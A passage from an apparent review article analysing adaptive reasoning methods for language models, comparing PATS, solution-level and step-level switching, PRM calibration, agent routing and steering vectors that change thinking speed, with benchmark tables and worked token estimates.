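| Redo until the score reaches 0.4 | 60.0% | 4,184 | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Full PATS | 61.3% | 2,808 | 65.0% | 23.3% |

The case for starting in complex mode rests on two AIME24 problems. On the other four benchmarks, a medium start was just as accurate on average, and on GSM8K a simple start lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points while using 30% fewer tokens. The team concludes that the starting mode should match the difficulty of the task. That would require estimating difficulty before the model writes anything, as query-level switching does.

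Redoing bad steps appears to matter more. Without it, average accuracy fell by 5.4 points, but seven AMC23 problems and two AIME24 problems account for about nine-tenths of the drop. Accuracy on AMC23 without redoing steps was 47.5%, compared with 52.5% for a constant width of two. Since the method never uses a width below two, it should not do worse, so chance probably explains part of the difference. On the three larger benchmarks, redoing steps improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 points.

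Unlimited retries scored 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than a single retry on all three of those benchmarks. Their main drawback is the extra tokens they use. On AIME24, they doubled token use from 5,821 to 11,622, and the model solved one problem fewer.

### Smaller models and other PRMs

If a method falls between two fixed widths in both accuracy and tokens used, switching widths may have achieved nothing. Sending a random share of the questions to the wider search and the rest to the narrower one could give the same result. The last column of the table estimates the accuracy of such a mixture using as many tokens as PATS, assuming that accuracy and tokens both change linearly with the share.

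| Model and PRM | Always 4 | Always 8 | PATS | Random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, main PRM | 58.4%, 2,618 tokens | 61.6%, 5,071 tokens | 61.3%, 2,808 tokens | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, main PRM | 51.2%, 2,996 tokens | 54.5%, 6,127 tokens | 53.0%, 3,289 tokens | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, main PRM | 40.1%, 3,146 tokens | 46.7%, 6,378 tokens | 42.6%, 3,994 tokens | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PRM800K version | 56.3%, 2,743 tokens | 58.3%, 5,276 tokens | 57.5%, 2,418 tokens | 56.1% |
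| Qwen2.5-7B, Math-Shepherd | 54.1%, 2,271 tokens | 54.5%, 4,168 tokens | 55.5%, 2,732 tokens | 54.2% |

PATS beat the mixture every time, but by only 0.8 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. That model benefits a lot from a wider search (its GSM8K score rose from 69.0% with two candidates to 84.8% with eight), so narrowing the search lowers its scores more. With this model, PATS scored below the constant width of eight on all five benchmarks. The small benchmarks exaggerate this result too, since five competition problems account for about 70% of the 4.1-point shortfall.

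The other two PRMs are less accurate. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested all three on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. The main PRM scored 73.5, the version trained on the human-labelled PRM800K data scored 56.5, and Math-Shepherd scored 31.5.

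With Math-Shepherd, increasing the width from two to eight raised average accuracy only from 53.5% to 54.5%. On MATH500, eight candidates did worse than four, at 74.2% against 77.4%. PATS finished a point above the constant width of eight, but matching that width is weak evidence for the method because it was barely better than a width of two.

### What a high score says about the next step

PATS ranks the candidates for the current step by score, then uses the winner's score to estimate how easy the next step will be and set the search width. Ranking works as long as better candidates get higher scores, but setting the width also requires the score's value to reflect how easy a step is, and neighbouring steps to be similar in difficulty. In the school-trip problem, the division is easy but the rounding that follows is tricky, so a high score on the division could make PATS consider too few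 candidates for the rounding.

A high score may also mean that the step was hard and only a wide search found a good candidate. If seven of eight candidates give 3.25 as the number of buses to hire and one gives four, the best score could be 0.95, and PATS would narrow the search after a step that the model usually gets wrong. The share of candidates with high scores would distinguish this case from an easy step, but PATS uses only the best score.

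Zhang and colleagues' training method for the main PRM gives another reason to separate correctness from ease. They took about 500,000 questions with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and had a model complete the solution eight times from each step. They labelled a step as wrong only if all eight completions failed, so a step counted as correct even if only one succeeded. A larger language model then judged the steps, and the team kept only the examples on which both methods agreed about where the error was. This trained the PRM to recognise mistakes, but a step can be free of mistakes while the rest of the problem remains very hard.

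In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested how well the same PRM's scores work as probabilities of success. They had several models continue from partial solutions many times and compared the share of right answers with the score. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the average gap was about 10 percentage points on MATH500 and 35 on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, and most of the errors were overestimates. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the gaps were larger, at 16 and 40 points. The PRM's score is based on the text, not on the ability of the model that has to continue it, so it isn't lower for a weaker model. This may partly explain why PATS helped the smallest model least.

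If a method sets its effort from the PRM score, overestimates can lead it to make too few attempts. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, a method needs about log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) attempts to have a probability C of at least one right answer. For C = 99%, that is two attempts if p is 0.9 and seven if p is 0.5. If the PRM score is 0.9 but the true probability is 0.5, the method makes two attempts and has only a 75% chance of getting at least one right answer. When Park and colleagues used the raw scores to choose how many complete solutions to sample, up to 64, the method sampled about one per question on MATH500, and the benefit of sampling disappeared.

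PATS doesn't collapse in this way, since it uses thresholds instead of this formula and widens the search again after a low score. On AIME24, the hardest benchmark, it used 67% as many tokens as a constant width of eight, compared with 48% on GSM8K. But the share was lowest, at 42%, on Minerva Math, where PATS got more than half of the answers wrong. The PRM evidently gave high scores to many steps in solutions that failed.

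One explanation is that PRMs are less reliable on unfamiliar material. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested the same PRM on 23 sets of mathematical problems. Its scores tracked correctness better on GSM8K and MATH, which resemble its training data, than on the rest. The scores were also less predictive earlier in a solution. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier.

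Some designers respond by making the early search wide regardless of the score. *PRM-BAS* (2025), which handles problems that combine text and images, keeps many partial solutions at first and reduces the number by a fixed amount per step until it reaches a minimum. PATS also starts wide, but two high scores in a row can cut it to two candidates early on, when the scores are least reliable. But a fixed schedule would narrow the search towards the end of every solution. Wang and colleagues found that correct solutions to the harder AMC23 problems used complex mode more often in the middle and late stages than correct solutions to MATH500 problems did, so a schedule might narrow the search where hard problems need it wide.

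### Whether the thresholds transfer

Wang and colleagues give one set of thresholds, chosen from the distribution of the PRM's scores and by experiment. A threshold of 0.85 is unlikely to mean the same thing for every PRM. Math-Shepherd was trained to predict how often a step leads to a right answer, so it should give a sound step in a hard problem a moderate score. The main PRM was trained to detect errors, so it should score the same step highly. Replacing one with the other changes how often PATS searches widely, even if both rank the candidates in the same order.

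The threshold is also easier to reach when the search is wider, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose that every candidate's correct score is 0.80 and that the PRM's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best score then averages about 0.83 with two candidates, 0.85 with four and 0.87 with eight. PATS would usually leave complex mode and stay in simple mode, even though the steps are equally good.

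Calibration can fix part of the problem. Park and colleagues retrained the PRM's final layer on solutions to 500 questions so that it predicted a range for the probability of success, and used the low end of that range to set the effort. The average gap on AIME problems fell from 35 points to 10 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They then varied the number of candidates per step, as PATS does, in a beam search that kept eight partial solutions and wrote up to eight candidates for each. On MATH500, the adaptive search used 58% as many generations as the full search and scored 85.6% instead of 86.8%. On the AIME problems, it used 74% as many and scored 18.3% instead of 21.7%. Two reasoning models scored higher with the adaptive search than with the full one on both benchmarks, with 37–52% of the generations. The calibration is specific to each answering model, so a new model needs new data.

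Two later proposals also add an uncertainty estimate to the score. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a PRM that estimates how reliable each score is and uses that estimate to decide when to stop and which uncertain partial solution to continue. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) predicts a calibrated distribution of future success, so a method can use a cautious value from it to set its budget.

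### When a wider search stops helping

PATS also assumes that eight candidates are better than four. With a poor PRM, they may be worse, since every additional wrong candidate is another chance for a wrong step to get a high score by accident. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimate the limit for the case in which one candidate is right and the others are equally wrong. If the right one deserves a score higher by Δ, and the PRM's errors have a standard deviation of σ, search should help as long as the number of candidates is no more than

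1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

This formula gives a required gap of about 1.5σ for four candidates and about 2σ for eight. The estimate is conservative because several candidates are often correct.

Dalal and colleagues ran beam searches on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. With the PRM Math-Shepherd scoring, keeping four partial solutions and generating four candidates for each raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.1% and a weaker Mistral model's from 42.3% to 51.2%. When each model's own confidence replaced the PRM, Qwen gained nothing, and the Llama and Mistral models lost 5.4 and 3.9 points. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) likewise found that results at widths of 4, 8 and 12 depended on how the PRM was trained.

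Math-Shepherd helped here but made little difference in the PATS experiments, which used different questions and a different search. PATS keeps only one partial solution, so a single inflated score can permanently replace a right step with a wrong one. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse this case and show that keeping more partial solutions reduces the risk, because several errors then have to occur together. Their training-free method keeps a set of high-scoring solutions that differ from one another, and it improved PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average.

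Cinquin and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against relying on width. They ran the same one-solution search as PATS with the same PRM and a specialised mathematics model. Increasing the width from 6 to 20 changed average accuracy from 71.6% to 71.2%. They also tried an adaptive width, generating candidates for a step until the expected improvement in the best score fell below a set threshold. This adjusted the effort on the current step instead of the next one, and scored 70.5% or 71.4%, depending on the threshold. Sampling eight complete solutions and choosing the one with the best final score reached 72.7% and used fewer tokens than the tree searches.

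At least one of those eight solutions was right on 79.8% of the problems, so the model often produced a correct solution that the PRM failed to choose. These results suggest that returns shrink quickly beyond four candidates. They don't rule out gains within the range PATS uses, two to eight, and PATS's own results show clear gains from two to four.

### Whether width amounts to slow thinking

Wang and colleagues liken their three modes to direct answering, ordinary chain of thought and the slow thinking of OpenAI's o1. The comparison is loose, because the slow mode, like DynaThink's, only draws more samples, though it selects among them with a PRM instead of a vote.

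*What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with more options. For each problem, it can choose a type of search and its width, and add self-criticism or numerical checks. The same PRM guides the search and picks the best of ten attempts. The system raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH500 from 71.2% with a single direct answer to 81.4%. The gains were smaller on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, where the PRM's judgements were less reliable.

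With reasoning models, a PRM's scores can control the length of the reasoning instead. *SAT* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) inserts a tag before each step to prompt the model to reason briefly, normally or in detail. A fourth tag encourages the model to wrap up when a problem appears too hard. The method defines difficulty as one minus the PRM's score, and enters the fast mode only when several recent steps all have a difficulty below 0.2. It returns to the normal mode only when the difficulty exceeds the threshold by a set margin. A single misleading score is therefore less likely to change the mode than in PATS, but SAT also reacts more slowly to a sudden rise in difficulty.

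### The computation that the token counts omit

PATS is training-free, but it depends on a trained PRM. The token counts include the candidates that PATS discards, but not the computation the PRM uses to score them.

Bilal and colleagues estimate computation as twice a model's number of parameters for each token it processes, and they count the PRM's computation too. By that measure, a PRM with 7 billion parameters roughly doubles the computation of an answering model of the same size, even if it reads each candidate only once. The PRM's share hardly affects the comparison between PATS and the fixed widths, since all of them need its scores, but it matters in any comparison with a method that has no PRM.

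For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the PRM takes nearly five times as much computation per token as the model it scores. If a unit is one token processed by a billion parameters, PATS takes about 3,994 × (1.5 + 7) ≈ 34,000 units per question with this model and gets 42.6% right. The 7-billion-parameter model with a narrow search, at a constant width of two, gets 55.5% right with little more than half the computation, about 1,354 × (7 + 7) ≈ 19,000 units. The PRM would add proportionally less to the waiting time than to the computation, because it reads the candidates instead of writing them.

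A smaller PRM would remove most of this overhead. Huang and colleagues trained one with only 30 million parameters to imitate a 7-billion-parameter PRM, using the text of each step and signs of the answering model's uncertainty, such as entropy. Training took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, and the small PRM kept over 80% of the performance of standard PRMs. When Qwen3-8B used it for switching, the model scored 95.8% on MATH500 with 3,215 tokens, compared with 95.6% and 5,166 tokens without switching. On AIME 2024, switching left the score at 66.7% and cut the tokens by 22%.

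## Does step-level switching beat solution-level switching?

When HDFlow finds a mistake, it rewrites the whole solution, while PATS can redo a single step. Redoing one step may take less computation, but it requires a check at every step, and each check can flag a correct step as wrong.

Suppose that a problem takes ten steps, each using 100 tokens in the fast mode and 400 in the slow mode, and that the fast mode fails only on the fourth step. A solution-level method writes a complete fast draft in 1,000 tokens, rejects it, and writes a slow solution in another 4,000, for a total of 5,000. A step-level method writes the same ten fast steps and redoes only the fourth, for a total of 1,400. Now suppose that the problem is easy and all ten fast steps are right. If the step-level check wrongly rejects two of them, the method uses 1,800 tokens, while a solution-level method that accepts the draft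 uses 1,000.

A solution-level method has fewer chances to wrongly reject sound work, but each wrong rejection wastes ten times as many tokens. If every check wrongly rejects sound work 5% of the time, both methods waste an average of 200 tokens per easy problem (10 × 0.05 × 400 for step-level and 0.05 × 4,000 for solution-level). The solution-level method therefore has an advantage on easy problems only if its one check is more reliable than a check on a single step. That is plausible, because a check at the end covers the whole argument, and PRM scores are more reliable late in a solution.

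Solution-level switching can also correct errors that step-level switching can't. If the step-level check misses an early mistake, the only way to correct it is to start the solution over.

### The comparison in the PATS paper

Wang and colleagues tested PATS against a solution-level baseline that uses the same answering model, the same PRM and the same three search widths:

1. The model writes a complete solution with two candidates per step.
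2. If the PRM gives the last step at least 0.75, the method accepts the solution.
3. Otherwise, the model starts again with four candidates per step, and the method applies the same test.
4. If that solution fails too, the model starts again with eight candidates per step, and the method returns the result.

The paper presents this as a simulation of solution-level switching, with HDFlow as the main example, but HDFlow's own check and slow mode both work differently.

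PATS averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 56.9% for the baseline, and used 7% fewer tokens. The table breaks down these results. The number of problems listed for GSM8K is the size of its standard test set, which the team presumably used.

| Benchmark | Problems | Solution-level baseline | PATS | Extra right answers | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.5%, 596 tokens | 94.8%, 856 tokens | about 4 | +44% |
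| MATH500 | 500 | 79.6%, 2,111 tokens | 80.6%, 2,068 tokens | 5 | −2% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 38.6%, 1,467 tokens | 43.0%, 1,930 tokens | 12 | +32% |
| AMC23 | 40 | 55.0%, 4,319 tokens | 65.0%, 3,366 tokens | 4 | −22% |
| AIME24 | 30 | 16.7%, 6,621 tokens | 23.3%, 5,821 tokens | 2 | −12% |

The average gives each benchmark the same weight, so a difference of six problems on AMC23 and AIME24 accounts for about 3.3 of the 4.4 points. These two benchmarks also account for all of the token savings except a small contribution from MATH500. If each problem counts equally instead, PATS leads by about 1.2 points (about 27 more correct answers out of 2,161) and uses about 15% more tokens.

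Neither weighting is correct for every purpose. On questions like those in GSM8K, step-level switching would use 44% more tokens to gain 0.3 points. On competition problems, it would save tokens and might improve accuracy, although six problems are too few to be sure. This roughly matches the ten-step example, where the step-level method saves most when the solution-level method would often have to start again.

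### Why PATS used more tokens on easy problems

Most of the extra tokens PATS uses on GSM8K are not due to granularity. PATS begins every solution with eight candidates, while the baseline begins with two. The version of PATS that also begins with two almost matched the baseline in both accuracy and tokens (600 against 596).

Across the five benchmarks, this version scored 2.5 points higher on average than the baseline and used 32% fewer tokens. When each problem counts equally, its lead shrinks to about 0.8 points, but it still uses 14% fewer tokens. This comparison is fairer than the headline one, and in it the step-level method has a small advantage in accuracy and a clearer one in token use.

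The advantage seems to come more from redoing steps than from adjusting the effort on the next one. The version of PATS that changes widths but never redoes a step averaged a point below the solution-level baseline. With each problem counted equally, the two had almost the same accuracy, and the baseline used fewer tokens.

The two methods also use different step scores. PATS responds to the score of every step, while the baseline uses only the last one, so a draft with a weak step in the middle passes if its last step scores well. This test was lax on Minerva Math, which supplies 12 of the 27 extra right answers. The baseline used only 232 more tokens per problem there than a constant width of two. Since a solution with four candidates per step averages 2,432 tokens, the baseline can have retried only about one problem in ten, although it got 61% of the problems wrong. A solution-level method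 that rejected drafts on their lowest step score would have retried more often. It might have closed some of the gap, but it would have used more tokens.

The baseline also wastes its retries, because after a third attempt it returns the new solution even if an earlier one scored higher. On AIME24 it used more than three times as many tokens as a constant width of two but solved the same number of problems. Returning the highest-scoring draft would have required no extra computation. Cinquin and colleagues' results suggest that letting the PRM choose among several complete solutions might have been an even stronger baseline.

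### Redoing one step or handing over the rest

The closest thing to an ablation of granularity is in *TRIM* (Kapoor, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which uses a small and a large model as its two modes. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote each step, and the main PRM from the PATS experiments scored it. If the score was below a threshold, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote that step, and the small model then carried on. In a second version, the large model wrote everything from the first rejected step onwards. The models, the PRM and the type of rule were the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of returning to the fast mode. In the ten-step example, handing over from the fourth step would use 3,200 tokens (400 for the first four fast steps and 2,800 for seven slow ones), compared with 1,400 for redoing only that step.

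The team also tested a solution-level method, adapted from the earlier AutoMix, with the same models and PRM. After the small model finishes its solution, the method combines the PRM's scores for all the steps and applies a rule fitted to training problems to determine whether the large model should answer instead.

Kapoor and colleagues measured how many tokens each method needed from the large model to close 95% of the accuracy gap between the small and large models. If the small model scored 60% and the large one 80%, a method would have to reach 79%. The table gives these tokens as a share of what the large model would write if it answered every question alone.

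| Benchmark | Redo one step | Hand over the rest | Judge the complete solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 25% | 39% | 54% |
| AIME | 43% | 68% | 81% |
| OlympiadBench | 47% | 66% | 72% |
| Minerva Math | 35% | 60% | 46% |

Redoing one step used the least compute on all four benchmarks. This is better evidence for step-level switching than the PATS comparison because it covers a range of compute budgets instead of a single setting. Rewriting a few steps was often enough. At one threshold, 49 AIME problems were solved only because the large model rewrote some of the steps, and in 37 of them it rewrote at most three.

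The advantage varied with the target. Recovering only half of the accuracy gap on AIME took 23% of the large model's usual tokens when it redid single steps and 25% when it took over the rest of the solution, a small difference. On Minerva Math, judging the complete solution did better than handing over the rest. When the large model was limited to 10% of its usual tokens, judging the complete solution also slightly beat redoing single steps, by 33.7% to 32.8%, or about two problems if the benchmark has its usual 272. Checking early evidently doesn't guarantee a saving if the slow mode then continues to the end.

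Kapoor and colleagues count only the tokens the large model writes. This leaves out the small model, the PRM and the text the large model must read before continuing the small model's solution. They estimate that including this reading would raise their method's total by at most 20%, which would not change its place in the table. They also timed their method with open models on their own hardware. With a 32-billion-parameter large model, answers took an average of 6 to 12 seconds, depending on the threshold, compared with 17 seconds for the large model alone. They did not time the solution-level method.

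The first and last columns still differ in their decision rules. The method in the first column compares a single score with a threshold, while the method in the last fits a rule to combined scores. For OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, that rule came from AIME problems, so the results in the last column may partly reflect how well the rule transfers.

### When the step-level signal is poor

A step-level method relies on its signal for many decisions, so it can lose its advantage if the signal gets worse. Kapoor and colleagues fed the PRM incorrectly formatted input to make its scores noisy. On OlympiadBench, the threshold method then needed 83% of the large model's tokens to recover 95% of the gap, up from 47%. The solution-level method needed fewer tokens than that with clean scores, but the team did not test it with noisy ones.

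A router trained by reinforcement learning on the noisy scores needed only 45%. It also uses the lowest score among the earlier steps, which helps it avoid using more compute on a solution that has probably already failed. Giving a router information about the whole solution can therefore make its step-level decisions more robust, but this version is not training-free because the router itself must be trained.

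Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, compared several ways of dividing mathematics problems between a small and a large model. A trained query-level router, which picks one model for the whole question, beat RSD, a step-level method whose accept-or-rewrite rule Kapoor and colleagues adapted.

With Google's Gemma 3 models, RSD averaged 43.8% accuracy and used about as much computation as the large model alone. The query-level router scored 44.7% with 7% less computation than RSD. With Qwen's mathematics models, RSD was more accurate, at 40.5% to the router's 36.3%, but used about three times as much computation. RSD's PRM was trained on the Qwen models' solutions, so it was probably less reliable on Gemma's.

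Lee and colleagues' own step-level method needs no PRM. It sends the next step to the large model when the small model's raw scores for the tokens it just wrote suggest low confidence. With Gemma, it matched the large model's 44.9% accuracy and used 18% less computation. All three methods chose between the same two models, yet one step-level method was more accurate than the query-level router and the other was less accurate, so the signal used to trigger switching mattered at least as much as the granularity.

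### Synergy of Thoughts against a cascade

Shang and colleagues compared Synergy of Thoughts with LLM-cascade, a solution-level method from 2023. The cascade has GPT-3.5 write 20 solutions and accepts their answer if they are consistent enough. Otherwise, GPT-4 attempts the whole problem three times.

Synergy of Thoughts did better than the cascade on all six tasks but cost more on five of them. On GSM8K, for example, the cascade scored 89.1% for $7.75, while the version of Synergy of Thoughts with open small models was 4.3 points more accurate and cost two-thirds more. The methods used different small models, so the gap can't be attributed to granularity alone.

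One of Shang and colleagues' variants removes this difference by using a single GPT-3.5 alongside GPT-4. On the trivia task, it scored 78.4% for $3.11, compared with 65.7% for $3.21 for the cascade. On the Game of 24, it solved 67% of the puzzles, compared with 8% for the cascade, but cost 11 times as much.

Breaking the puzzle into moves accounts for most of the huge gap on the Game of 24, and it would help without any switching. Tree-of-thoughts search, which also works move by move but uses GPT-4 throughout, solved nearly as many puzzles as the GPT-3.5 variant. In the cascade's slow mode, GPT-4 writes complete solutions, which rarely works on these puzzles, so no rule for switching to that mode could raise the score much. The trivia result is closer to a test of switching, but the task has only two steps. The methods also use different signals there, since one relies on scores for each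 step and the other on agreement between finished answers.

### Agents that choose at every action

The case for step-level switching is stronger for AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions and see the result of each before choosing the next. An agent may not be able to start again after a failed attempt, because it may already have sent an email or deleted a file. The difficulties it faces also depend on what it finds along the way, which a method based only on the question can't account for.

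Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, tested this on 100 tasks involving calendars, email, files and search, with about four actions each. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters proposed each action, and a trained gate decided whether a model with 7 billion parameters should choose it instead. The large model chose 30% of the actions under each of the following methods:

| Method | Tasks completed |
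|---|---|
| Trained gate at each action | 69% |
| Random choice of actions | 60% |
| One model chosen for the whole task | 57% |

The small model alone completed 48% of the tasks and the large one 82%. The gate's 12-point lead over the query-level router, which chooses one model per task, is unlikely to be chance, but the 95% interval is wide, from 2 to 22 points. The gate's lead over random switching could be chance (p = 0.11). Since random switching did at least as well as the router, the router may have been bad at recognising hard tasks. Younesi did not include a solution-level method.

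Other work trains the answering model itself to adjust its reasoning. *Think Fast and Slow* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes CogRouter, which chooses one of four reasoning depths before each action. At the shallowest, the agent acts at once. At the second, it first notes its situation and the available actions. At the third, it also reflects on what it has already tried, and at the fourth, it imagines the consequences of several possible actions.

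Training starts from GPT-4o's successful attempts at the tasks, with a random depth assigned to each step. Reinforcement learning then has the model attempt tasks itself and strengthens the behaviour that led to success. For every step of a successful attempt, the model writes out its reasoning at all four depths, and the depths that make the action taken more probable get more of the credit.

In simulated household tasks and science experiments, a CogRouter agent based on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 82.3% of the time, using an average of 1,641 tokens per task. AdaptThink, which has only two modes and rewards the attempt as a whole, succeeded 63.0% of the time, using 1,343 tokens. This difference could come from the number of modes, the training or the granularity.

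Another of Yang and colleagues' comparisons suggests that being able to switch at each step helps little unless training teaches the agent when to switch. A second agent had the same starting point and could also choose a depth before each action, but they trained it with a standard form of reinforcement learning that credits every step of an attempt equally. It succeeded 68.3% of the time and used 4,367 tokens, because it had learned to choose the deepest level for about three-quarters of its steps in the household tasks.

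CogRouter's choices support the idea that the need for deliberation varies within a task. In the science experiments, it used the deepest level for 22% of its first steps and 7% of later ones, while immediate responses rose from about half at the start to 95% at the end. The ablations changed the training and the measure of confidence, but they did not include an agent that had to keep one depth for a whole task, which would have tested granularity directly.

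Query-level and step-level switching can also be combined. *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents HaluSearch, which is designed to reduce factual errors and trains a separate model to switch at both levels. The model first decides whether the question needs a tree search. If so, it decides at each sentence whether to write one continuation or ten. This could avoid the false alarms in the easy ten-step problem, because a question that goes straight to the fast mode never reaches the step-level check.

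Cheng and colleagues varied only the threshold for slow thinking. When the method always used the slow mode, it answered 42.6% of a set of factual questions correctly and took 53.3 seconds per question. With the highest threshold, it scored 37.6% and took 25.4 seconds. They didn't test either level of switching alone, so it isn't clear how much of the time saved comes from each.

### An experiment that would settle the question

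None of these studies varies only the switching point while keeping the modes, the signal and the budget the same. An experiment that did so would also have to separate the effect of checking early from the effect of redoing only a small part, since step-level methods usually combine the two. The ten-step problem with a hard fourth step shows how much each could save.

| When the check happens | What the method redoes | Tokens |
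|---|---|---|
| After the complete draft | Everything, in the slow mode | 5,000 |
| After each step | The fourth step and everything after it, in the slow mode | 3,200 |
| After the complete draft | The fourth step in the slow mode, then the rest in the fast mode | 2,000 |
| After each step | Only the fourth step, in the slow mode | 1,400 |

The third version, which the studies above did not test, keeps the first three steps of a finished draft and continues from there. In this example, it gets most of the saving of step-level switching even though it checks late. The check can also use the complete solution.

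All four versions could use the same PRM and the same hybrid-reasoning model, with extended reasoning off for fast steps and on for slow ones. To keep the signal the same, the late checks would reject a draft if any step scored below the threshold. Redoing only the rejected steps would then almost always take fewer tokens at a given threshold, so the main question is accuracy. A complete slow solution might correct mistakes that the PRM missed, which could justify the extra tokens. The experimenters would therefore have to try a range of thresholds for each version and compare accuracy at the same total compute, including discarded text, PRM scoring and rereading. A fifth version that redid steps at random would show how much the signal contributes.

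The experiment would need far more problems than the competition benchmarks contain. If 10% of the problems are solved by only one of the two methods, detecting a true accuracy gap of 1.2 points with 80% probability takes about 5,400 problems, by the usual formula for paired results (2.8² × 0.10 / 0.012²). A gap of 4.4 points would take only about 400.

Evaluations should also report results by the number of hard steps. When one step out of ten is hard, redoing only the hard steps saves 3,600 tokens compared with redoing the whole solution. With five hard steps it saves 2,000 tokens, and with ten it saves none.

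## Changing speed inside a single chain of thought

PATS and TRIM evaluate a step after the model has written it, and discard its tokens if they redo the step. With a reasoning model, a method could instead adjust how elaborately the model writes during generation. A reasoning model's chain of thought often mixes difficult planning with routine arithmetic, so changing speed at the right tokens would shorten the arithmetic without changing the planning. This requires a way to change speed mid-chain and a way to decide when to do it.

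### How an opening word sets the speed

In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) noticed that a model's first word correlated with the length of its reasoning. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, answer the MATH-500 problems and sorted its responses by length. The 100 shortest averaged 262 tokens and tended to begin with "To" or "First", while the 100 longest averaged about 24,400 tokens and tended to begin with "Okay" or "Alright".

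The model might simply open differently on easy problems, so the team made it begin every chain with "To". Across benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, its responses became 5.4 times shorter and it kept 60% of its usual accuracy. For a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, responses became 3.3 times shorter and the model kept 68% of its usual accuracy. A model that normally gets 60% of questions right would get 36% right if it kept 60% of its accuracy. Setting the opening word has a strong effect but gives only coarse control, and it only works at the start of the chain.

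Lin and colleagues could not explain the effect, but Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace such triggers to training data in *Mid-Think*. Developers often train reasoning models on chains of thought written by other reasoning models, and many of those chains begin with "Okay". In Qwen3-8B, later tokens drew heavily on this word when extended reasoning was on, and on the line break after the marker that closes an empty reasoning section when it was off.

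Mid-Think puts both cues in one prompt. The prompt contains an empty, closed reasoning section, followed by a new tag and the word "Okay". The model then reasons for an intermediate length. The table shows accuracy and average tokens. As for PATS, the last column gives the estimated accuracy of a random mixture of the two fixed modes that uses as many tokens as Mid-Think.

| Model and benchmark | Reasoning off | Mid-Think | Reasoning on | Random mixture |
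|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 86.3%, 899 | 92.1%, 2,589 | 94.4%, 4,904 | 89.7% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, MATH-500 | 75.6%, 1,047 | 89.4%, 3,333 | 90.6%, 4,031 | 87.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 60.8%, 1,045 | 72.6%, 2,062 | 85.6%, 4,345 | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 40.8%, 760 | 49.7%, 2,212 | 65.9%, 9,931 | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, LiveCodeBench | 46.8%, 509 | 62.7%, 2,147 | 72.3%, 8,959 | 51.7% |

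Mid-Think beats the mixture by 2 to 11 points in every row, so it does more than average the two modes. On LiveCodeBench's programming problems, though, it is 10 to 16 points less accurate than full reasoning.

The trigger has to match the model. Qwen3-8B scored 92.3% on MATH-500 with "Okay" but 82.2% with "We", about the same as with reasoning off. "We" did work on DASD-4B-Thinking, whose training examples begin with "We need". Mid-Think adds a third mode that a query-level method could choose, but it keeps one speed for the whole chain.

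### Finding the direction from slow to fast

To change speed midway, Lin and colleagues act on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text so far at each layer of the network. They look for a steering vector, a direction in these numbers that leads from slow reasoning to fast, and add it to the hidden states as the model writes. They extract it as follows:

1. The model solves 7,500 training problems from MATH in both modes. The team keeps the pairs in which both solutions are right, about 6,000.
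2. They cut each fast solution after its first two steps and the slow one at about the same length.
3. The model reads each excerpt, and they record its hidden state at the last token, layer by layer.
4. They subtract the slow state from the fast one in half of the pairs they use, and the fast from the slow in the other half.
5. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most, gives one vector per layer. The team sets its sign so that it points towards fast reasoning.

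The reversal in step 4 matters because principal component analysis subtracts the average before measuring variation. If every difference pointed from slow to fast, that shared direction would be in the average and would be removed. The excerpts also need to be the right length. A single opening word would mostly capture the difference between "To" and "Okay". Whole solutions would include the signal that the reasoning is over, and adding that signal at every token might make the model stop too soon.

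While the model writes, the method replaces the hidden state h with h + s·v at chosen layers, where v is the steering vector and s is its strength. Positive values of s speed the model up and negative values slow it down. The team steers only later layers, such as layers 19 to 27 of the 28 in the 7-billion-parameter model, because these separate the two modes most clearly.

Constant steering gives a gradual trade-off between token use and accuracy. For the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over four benchmarks, s = 4 cut tokens by 15% and accuracy by 1.1 points, s = 8 cut tokens by 33% and accuracy by 2.3 points, and s = 16 cut tokens by 60% and accuracy by 11.2 points. Slow steering at s = −4 increased tokens by 21% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The effect of a given strength varies between models. At s = 16, the 32-billion-parameter R1 model lost 24.9 points of accuracy, while QwQ-32B,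 another reasoning model, lost 3.4.

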